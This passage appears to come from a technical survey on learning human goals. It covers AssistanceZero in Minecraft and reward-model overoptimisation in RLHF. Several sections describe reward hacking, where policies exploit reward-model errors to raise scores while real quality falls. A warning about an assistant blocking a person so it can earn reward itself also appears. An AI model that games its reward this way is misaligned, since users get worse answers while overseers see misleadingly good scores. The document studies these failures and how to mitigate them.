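A mentor may not be available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. At each step the agent can abstain, for a reward of 0, or follow a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 but has no limit on its losses. The agent knows that the policy works in one familiar situation, and that the policy's reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that situation.

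Standard exploration algorithms try everything once, which can be disastrous when some mistakes cannot be undone. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough that their average distance is infinite, an agent that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss. But an agent that always abstains never improves, because it never learns what its policy would have earned.

In some environments no strategy works. Suppose all 1,000 situations an agent will face are at a distance of 1,000, and $L$ is 1. The policy might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. Trying it even once could lose 999, but never trying it could forgo a total of 1,000. Liaw and Plaut prove that, in general, no algorithm can make the average loss per step go to zero when every situation is this unfamiliar.

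The paper's algorithm sets a boundary around the familiar situation, and the boundary is further out if the agent will run for longer. The agent always abstains outside the boundary and acts inside it unless the evidence already shows that acting is harmful, so it explores quite freely where a mistake would be tolerable. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average loss per step goes to zero, although slowly when situations have many dimensions. The method also needs a safe way to do nothing, which a surgical robot may have before an operation but not halfway through one.

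## A Minecraft assistant that has to infer the goal

The agents in the last section learned from a mentor's advice or example, but people also give evidence of what they want while working on their own tasks. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft without showing it the plans. The task is an assistance game, like the off-switch game, but with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies.

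### A planning problem with one hidden fact

An assistance game has two players, a person and an assistant, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward. At step $t$ the environment is in state $s_t$, the person takes action $a^H_t$ and the assistant takes action $a^R_t$. The reward also depends on $\theta$, the person's goal, which only the person knows at first. The person's policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ can use the goal, while the assistant's policy $\pi_R$ can use only what has happened so far. Together they should maximise

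$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the shared reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

Finding the best policies for both players at once is hard, because each depends on the other. Suppose instead that the designer fixes the person's policy by specifying how a person with any given goal would act in any situation. The assistant can then treat the person as part of the environment. It can see the state, so the only thing it doesn't know is the person's goal $\theta$, which never changes. It updates its beliefs about $\theta$ by Bayes' rule after each of the person's actions.

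Planning problems with hidden facts are called partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Rohin Shah and colleagues with showing in 2020 that finding the best assistant for a fixed human policy is a POMDP.

Shah explained why this matters on the podcast TalkRL, using the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office and can't be reached, and the robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants and then finish the pie. The robot doesn't need to be risk-averse to choose this plan, because it has a higher expected reward than guessing the filling.

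A system that first learns a reward function and then acts on it can't make such a plan. Once it starts to act, it learns nothing more, so only the mean of its posterior matters. It may also ask too much beforehand. Alice's reward function includes where she would like to hide if Martians landed, but a robot that learns and plans at the same time has no reason to ask, because the answer is unlikely to affect what it does. Such a robot can also learn while it helps. If Alice starts to collect ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl.

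*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) derives the hedging mathematically for an agent that will learn the true reward function later and can learn nothing about it before then. The best policy balances expected reward against the ability to do well later under a range of possible reward functions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues added a penalty to get this effect in their simulated kitchen, but in this setting it follows from maximising expected reward.

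### The building game

Laidlaw and colleagues use a world of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which makes more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment. The goals are houses that volunteers built for an earlier project, shrunk to fit where necessary. The test houses are different from the training houses. The person sees the goal as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions, and they can't talk to each other.

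A correct placement or removal earns +1 and an incorrect one earns −1. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a probability $p$ that a block belongs in an empty location, and that otherwise the location should stay empty. Placing the block is worth $p - (1-p) = 2p-1$ on average. If the only alternative is never to place it, the assistant should place it when $p$ is above one half.

Waiting is often another option. Suppose the person's next move will reveal whether the block belongs, and the assistant has nothing else to do. Laidlaw and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 in training, so waiting is worth $0.95p$. If the assistant could never remove a block, it should place this one at once only if $2p-1 > 0.95p$, which means $p$ above about 95%. But in this game it can break a misplaced block on its next move and recover the point. Placing the block at once is then worth

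$$p - (1-p) + 0.95(1-p),$$

which is better than waiting whenever $p$ is above 50%. The assistant has the same belief and the same attitude to risk in both cases, and the threshold moves from 95% to 50% only because it can undo its mistakes. The building game therefore tests how well an assistant acts on a guess when most errors are cheap. It has little in common with Lavaland, where one wrong step can be a disaster.

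Timing matters even when errors do little harm. In a smaller building task, *MindZero* (2026) describes a helper that saves little time if it infers the goal late, and can lose a lot if it commits too early to the wrong one.

### An assistant that learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. PPO easily learned to build a house when the goal was visible, but the assistant it trained contributed nothing when the goal was hidden.

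Early in training, an assistant places blocks mostly at random. If one in ten is right, each placement earns −0.8 on average, while doing nothing earns 0, so the strongest training signal favors not building. The rewards that might teach it anything subtler are noisy, because they also depend on what the person does and because even a sensible guess is sometimes wrong. The assistant ended up building little or nothing. Without extra incentives, it wandered about or repeatedly placed and broke the same block.

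The researchers then rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, which made it slightly more useful. They warn that this change could be dangerous, since an assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from working so that it could do the work itself.

### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero, the method that worked, extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero chooses moves by tree search, simulating many sequences of moves and favouring those that lead to good positions. The search requires the state and reward that follow each move. In the building game, the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on the hidden goal, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both.

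A neural network takes the history $h$ of the game and produces four outputs. As in AlphaZero, two of them are a probability for each action the assistant might take, $\pi(a \mid h)$, and an estimate of future reward. The other two predict the person's next action and the goal. The network can't list $10^{400}$ possible houses, so it predicts the goal by giving a probability for each block type at each of the 1,100 locations.

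The search then builds a tree of possible futures. At each point it picks the assistant's action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the action's average result in the simulations so far, and $N$ counts how often the search has tried it. The second term favours actions that the network recommends and the search has rarely tried. The search next draws an action for the person from the network's prediction, works out the new state, and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals:

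$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h'),$$

where $h'$ is the history after both actions. It repeats these steps until it reaches a position it has not simulated before. There the network estimates the reward still to come, and the search uses that estimate to update the averages for the actions that led there. After 100 such simulations in training, or 20 in testing, the assistant chooses an action according to how often the search tried it.

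The network processes the simulated history again after each simulated move by the person, so its prediction of the goal can become more precise during the search. The search can therefore assign value to waiting, even though the method doesn't reward learning for its own sake.

After each batch of games, training moves the network's action probabilities towards the search's choices, its estimate of future reward towards the reward that followed, and its predictions of the person's actions and the house towards the real ones. The simulator contains the real house, so the network can be trained on the goal directly instead of having to infer it from a noisy score. Another term in the training loss keeps the network's predictions from shifting too far towards the most recent houses.

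### Results in simulation

Laidlaw and colleagues paired each assistant with a model of a person that had learned to imitate human players. Averages over 1,000 games with new houses were:

| Assistant | Goal completed | Actions by the human model | Share of the goal built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best modified version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
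| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the human model finished more of the house in 21% fewer actions. The assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and let the network act directly, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during the game. In a separate test, removing the assistant's memory of earlier moves reduced its share of the work from 25% to about zero, which suggests that it was inferring the goal from what the person had done.

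The PPO assistant's inaction was a failure to learn, although it could look like caution because the assistant was unsure of the goal and left the house alone. AssistanceZero faced the same houses and penalties and found a great deal of useful work. An assistant that held back because it was uncertain would start to help as the evidence built up, but the PPO assistant stayed unhelpful throughout.

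Doing nothing was still better than acting without being able to infer the goal. One version of PPO did build, but its net contribution was −14.4%, meaning the houses were less complete than if the human model had worked alone. The best version of PPO that was also trained to predict the goal contributed only 2.8%, so an assistant apparently needs a way to plan with its predictions too.

### The model of the person

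AssistanceZero learns to help whatever human model its designers supply, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. They recorded 18 games played by five people, with an experienced player as the assistant in half of the games. In ten minutes, the people in their comparison completed 80% of the goal on average. Models that maximised reward completed at least 99% but predicted people's actions badly. A model that only imitated people predicted their actions well but completed 41%, probably because its small errors accumulated. piKL, which combines imitation with search, completed 75% and predicted people's actions almost as well as the imitation model did.

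Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models were the least helpful across the other human models, and those trained with piKL were generally the most helpful. With the chosen piKL model as the builder, AssistanceZero cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179 and itself completed 26% of the goal.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this with two assistants trained more like commercial ones. One worked like the autocomplete in a programming tool, predicting what the person would do next and acting only when it was confident. It built 2.3% of the goal. They also trained the other to imitate the expert assistant, and it built 2.9%.

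An assistant with a wrong model of the person it is helping can be worse than no assistant. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), some simulated people who were still learning what they liked did better alone than with an assistant that assumed they already knew.

Even an accurate model of how people build alone may not fit how they build with a helper. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what an action reveals depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done with a different goal. Someone who wants help with a tower might build an unusual corner first so that the assistant can infer the goal. An assistant trained with a fixed model of a person who never signals this way could fail to recognize the signal.

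Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption of a fixed policy in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. They gave the first provably efficient algorithms for assistance games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly, and measured success against the best pair of policies in hindsight. The person's preferences may change from round to round, but the sequence must be set before play begins. They also proved fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn without this restriction.

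### Sixteen players

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each built the same house five times. They first built it alone for practice, then did four more builds in varying order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. The researchers did not tell them which assistant they had. The players rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5 on average, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0, on a scale starting at 1. The 90% margins of error were between 0.3 and 0.5, so the gap between the two AI assistants is clear despite the small sample. The players also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone.

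In one game, the assistant watched a player outline the foundation, which it then dug out. Digging a foundation requires little knowledge of the finished house. If 19 out of 20 houses that fit the evidence need a certain block removed, removing it is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, while placing a decoration found in only one of the 20 is worth −0.9. An assistant that maximises expected reward will therefore dig first and leave the decorations until it knows more, much as Shah's robot starts with the crust.

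The assistant also learned from single corrections. In another game it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. Suppose the assistant had been 80% sure that the walls should be high. Suppose also that a player breaks a top block 30% of the time if it doesn't belong and 1% of the time if it does. After one broken block, the probability that the walls are too high rises from 20% to

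$$\frac{0.2\times0.3}{0.2\times0.3+0.8\times0.01} \approx 88\%.$$

Removing each of the other top blocks is then worth about 0.76. Players specifically praised this behaviour. It resembles what the off-switch game was meant to produce, except that the assistant both stops when someone objects and applies the objection to the rest of the wall.

### From blocks to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the same approach could train a language model. The messages would be the actions, and the goals would come from a large collection of written task descriptions. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For a programming assistant, the goal could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. Rewarding the assistant for the result of the whole conversation would give it a reason to ask questions. It would also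 have less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would be given the real task.

Houses are much easier to specify than most requests. The building game scores every block exactly, and its goals can be described location by location. Nobody can describe everything a person might mean by "tidy up this report" that way. The judge in the proposed scheme would also be a learned model, which could make mistakes.

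Work from 2026 adopts parts of this plan. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulated user, freezes it, and then trains an assistant against it by reinforcement learning. The assistant sees only the public conversation, much as the Minecraft assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also treats the user as part of the environment, and notes that this view reveals one source of the gap between training with simulated users and working with real ones. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) notes that the simulated user in common tests of tool-using agents knows the full task, which real users may not.

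In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) keep closer to the original mathematics. They write that existing methods for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals and conversations in natural language. Their assistant uses a language model to propose a few things the user might mean and to weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's possible replies to a question, and asks it only if it expects asking to be more useful than acting immediately. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, the assistant often calculated that asking first had no benefit, for much the same reason that the Minecraft assistant can place a block it is only 60% sure of.

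## Language models trained against a single learned reward

The Minecraft assistant trained in a simulator that contained the finished house, so every block earned the correct reward. Nobody has such a score for a helpful answer to a question. Developers of chat assistants usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a point estimate of the reward function to people's comparisons and then trains a language model to score well on it.

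### From comparisons to a trained model

Liu and colleagues describe training in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then generate several answers to each of many prompts and ask people which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $\hat r(x,y)$. Developers often build it from a language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number, and they fit it by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, now called the policy $\pi$, so that its answers score higher.

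A policy trained only for score could drift a long way from sensible text, so developers add a penalty:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally from the first stage, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the policy's probabilities match the reference model's, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely produces. If the reference model produces an answer once in 1,000 samples and the policy produces it every time, the divergence is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

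The best policy has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

This follows because the objective for one prompt equals $\tau\log Z(x) - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one becomes about 7 times as likely at $\tau = 0.5$ and about 22,000 times at $\tau = 0.1$. Real training only approximates this solution.

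Developers can also use the reward model without further training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the reference model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. The usual formula for this procedure's KL divergence from the reference model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 nats for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

### Why the best-looking answer is overrated

Suppose ten answers are equally good, and each score has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Every score is right on average. The highest of the ten is nevertheless too high by about 1.54 on average, because the answer that comes out on top is the one with the luckiest error. The excess grows with the number of answers and the size of the errors:

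| Number of equally good answers | Average excess, error 0.5 | Average excess, error 1 | Average excess, error 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 3.08 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 2.51 | 5.02 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 3.24 | 6.48 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 3.85 | 7.70 |

Doubling the error doubles the excess. The number of answers has a weaker effect, with the excess growing roughly like $\sqrt{2\log n}$.

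Real answers differ in quality, so a high score is partly deserved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much. If true rewards and errors are independent, normal and centred on zero, with variances $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_Z^2$, an answer with score $s$ has an average true reward of

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_Z^2}\,s.$$

When an answer's true quality and the error in its score both have variance 1, its expected quality is half its score. On average, the highest-scoring of ten answers has a score of 2.18 and a quality of 1.09, and the highest-scoring of a thousand has a score of 4.58 and a quality of 2.29. Choosing from more answers still improves quality, but by half as much as it raises the score.

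A Bayesian learner with an accurate prior avoids the bias, which maximum likelihood does not correct. If each score is a posterior mean, the chosen answer's true value equals its score on average, however many answers there were to choose from. In the first example, a learner who knew that the ten answers were equally good would give them all the same score.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

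Measuring true quality throughout optimisation would have taken a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

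With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. A larger $\beta$ means the gains wear off sooner. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. For best-of-$n$, the whole gain has gone at twice the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

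Training the reward model on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, whereas training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to it.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may overrate length, and the policy will then write answers so long that the extra words no longer help. Independent, normally distributed errors in the score can't explain the decline, because true quality would still rise with the score.

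An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a rare answer can cause this. The reference model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a fair one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% a misleading feature. Suppose that only the bad answer has this feature, with a value of 1, so the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The closed-form solution then gives:

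| Penalty strength $\tau$ | Good answer | Fair answer | Bad answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 28% | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

As the penalty weakens, the policy at first mostly replaces fair answers with good ones. As it weakens further, the policy replaces good answers with bad ones. The score rises throughout. This reward model would correctly rank about 92% of random pairs of different answers from the reference model.

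An imperfect reward model doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so optimising it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation makes more common.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any given answer is relevant to a prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

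$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from data comes from the same mathematics as the selection effect. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so the system can at most find the best of $2M$ draws. Once $K$ passes $\log(1+2pM)$, moving further from the reference model can't raise the ceiling but gives the policy more room to exploit errors. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. With $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by 38%.

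Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the peak gold score, using the gold scores to find the best value of $n$, which a developer without a gold model can't do. For their smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so this result alone isn't enough to choose between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. The pattern held when random errors changed a third of the labels.

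The same decline occurs without a reward model trained on comparisons. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to satisfy an inexpensive AI judge that checked each answer against a written list of criteria. They tracked quality with a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheaper judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. When the researchers left out a random half of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on meeting the same ones every time, the fall shrank to 16.4 points. The stronger judge is also imperfect, but a constant bias in it could not make its score fall while the cheaper judge's score rose.

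Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to people's preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that overoptimisation occurs with these methods too, sometimes before training has completed one pass through the data.

### Accurate on the data, wrong about the best answer

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that a maximum-likelihood reward can converge on the truth, as measured on the data, and still produce a poor policy. They measure the error in the reward weights by

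$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma} = \sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^{\top},$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the difference in features between the two answers in comparison $i$. This measure counts an error heavily if it affects many of the comparisons and lightly if it affects few. A policy that picks the highest-scoring answer may depend on exactly the errors that count lightly.

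Suppose three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 0 and −1. People compare A with B a thousand times and C with B once, so the learner estimates the gap between A and B well. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood pushes C's estimated reward as high as the learner allows. If that limit is 5 above B, the policy chooses C and gets 3 less reward than it would from A. The estimate for C is off by 6, but the root-mean-square error over all 1,001 comparisons is only about $\sqrt{36/1001} = 0.19$. The average loss in reward is 0.27 × 3, or about 0.8, and more comparisons of A with B would not reduce it.

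The comparisons need to include enough of the answers the policy might choose, a condition researchers call data coverage. Zhu and colleagues prove that in one problem with four actions, the maximum-likelihood policy loses at least 0.1 on average for any number $n$ of comparisons. The loss of a policy that marks down poorly covered actions shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

A sensible prior also helps in the example above. With a standard normal prior on each reward, a learner that saw C win once would put C's posterior mean only about 1.4 above B's, and would still choose A. The mistake therefore came from the choice of point estimate, and using the posterior mean would have avoided it without giving extra weight to uncertainty.

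Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. If a reward model's average error is low enough for a given data distribution, the resulting policy will have low regret, meaning that it earns nearly as much true reward as the best policy. But for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret, so developers can't rely on one accuracy target for every dataset. Similar problems remain when developers add the usual penalties for moving away from the reference model.

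### When labels are very few

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, studied simulated robots that learn from as few as 100 comparisons and identified two faults that make each other worse. The first is the runaway estimate from the flight example. When a reward model is fitted to a few consistent labels, training pushes it to widen the gap between the winner's reward and the loser's without limit.

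The second fault arises when the robot estimates the long-run value of its actions. Each estimate uses the estimated value of the action that looks best at the next step, so the selection effect adds error at every step. If it adds 0.1 each time and the discount factor is 0.99, the total error is about 10.

Bai and colleagues fixed the first fault by training on softened labels, in which the winner counts as preferred with probability $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1. The ideal gap is then finite:

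$$\hat r(\text{winner}) - \hat r(\text{loser}) = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about 2.9 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. For the second fault, they computed a more conservative value estimate using only actions the robot had already tried, and kept the policy close to what that estimate recommended. Over six tasks with 100 to 4,000 comparisons, the method reached 94% of the performance of an agent trained on the true reward. The best earlier method reached 70%. A program supplied error-free labels in these tests, so they show the effect of having few labels, not of having unreliable ones. Softening also treats a pair that people compared once and a pair that they compared a thousand times with the same result alike, so it limits overconfidence without measuring how much evidence there is.

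### Why one reward model is often enough

Despite these failures, training against a single reward model has worked well in practice, and theory now explains part of its success. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that refits its estimate after every comparison and uses it without adjusting for uncertainty. If the true preferences are among the candidates the learner considers, its total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

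The KL penalty lets the learner keep collecting evidence about every answer the reference model might give, without deliberately exploring. With rewards between 0 and 1, the closed-form solution can't change any answer's probability under the reference model by more than a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$, so each of these answers keeps some chance of appearing. But the bound on regret is also proportional to $e^{1/\tau}$, which is 2.7 at $\tau = 1$ and 22,000 at $\tau = 0.1$, so the guarantee is strong only if the penalty is fairly strong. The bound also compares the learner with the best policy under the penalised objective, which may give up a good deal of reward to stay near the reference model.

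In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) judges a reward model only by whether it ranks the best answer first. If the candidate reward functions include the true one, and the best answer under each candidate leads by a clear margin, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. A reward model can identify the best answer long before it has learned exactly how much better that answer is.

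This is compatible with the failure that Zhu and colleagues proved. Kang's comparisons come from the reference model, so any answer the model can give keeps appearing as the data grow. If C appeared in 1% of the comparisons instead of in just one, the learner would eventually learn that it was a bad choice. But this may take a long time for an answer that the reference model gives once in a million tries. A margin between the best answer and the runner-up is also a strong assumption when two good essays differ by a few words.

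Developers can also stop training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline in true reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping, because the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

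Fresh comparisons address the problem more directly, because people judge the unusual answers the policy has begun to give. Gao and colleagues predicted that dividing the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model in each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score. By this formula, the second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds and also found diminishing returns, with most methods improving little after the third. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences, though a little overoptimisation remained.

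The best approach was to train each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restart the policy from the original fine-tuned model. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version had trouble recovering. Reward models also may not be reusable. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues, 2022) studied how learned rewards can fail when used to train new policies from scratch. The comparisons used to update a reward model alongside one policy may not include the mistakes another policy would make.

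A developer may therefore lose little by using one reward model if they have plenty of comparisons drawn from the current policy, a moderate penalty and regular human checks. The case for one model is weaker when comparisons are scarce or the policy has to move far from its starting point.

### What a KL penalty cannot do

The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model and doesn't account for uncertainty about the reward. Even if the learner has a full posterior over reward functions, the penalty is the same under each of them, so the best policy still depends on the posterior only through its mean, as the flight assistant's choice did.

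Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and both have the same estimated reward, but people have compared one a thousand times and the other never. The policy will give both with the same probability. The penalty can also discourage an answer that everyone agrees is excellent. If the reference model finds a correct proof once in a thousand tries, a policy that always gives that proof has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference model, the same as one that always gives an equally rare nonsensical answer. Distance from the reference model is a rough proxy for uncertainty when the comparisons used that model's answers, because people will have seen more of its common answers than its rare ones. If the answers came from a different model, distance may not be even a rough proxy.

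The penalty can also fail when the reward model makes rare but large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer in a million by 1,000 points. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the reference model. If the reward model instead overrates one answer in a trillion by a million points, the policy can gain the same 10 points by giving such answers once in 100,000 tries, with a divergence of 0.00015 nats. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can therefore reach any average score with almost no divergence while being no more useful than the reference model.

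Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the policy's true quality without limit. The two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, so this kind of failure may be uncommon at present. But they think real errors probably depend on true quality, as in the example with three answers, where the whole error fell on the worst one.

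A small reported KL divergence can also be misread if it is an average per token (the word or part of a word that a model writes at each step) rather than a total over the whole answer. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions came to write longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL divergence from the reference model stayed below 0.01. A divergence that small over whole answers couldn't account for the drop. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event, including a correct answer, can change by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, which is 6 percentage points at the logged value of 0.00725. With so few questions, chance may explain part of the drop. The logged figure may also be an average per token. At 0.007 nats per token, the divergence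 over a 300-token answer is about 2 nats, enough to change most of what the answer contains.

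## Reward models that disagree: penalising uncertain answers

A KL penalty doesn't depend on how many comparisons support a score. To find out which scores are poorly supported, a developer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same comparisons and look at where they disagree. The models differ because of randomness in training, such as the random starting values of the layer that outputs the score and the random order of the comparisons. Their scores for an answer end up close together if the comparisons determine that score, but can differ widely if they don't.

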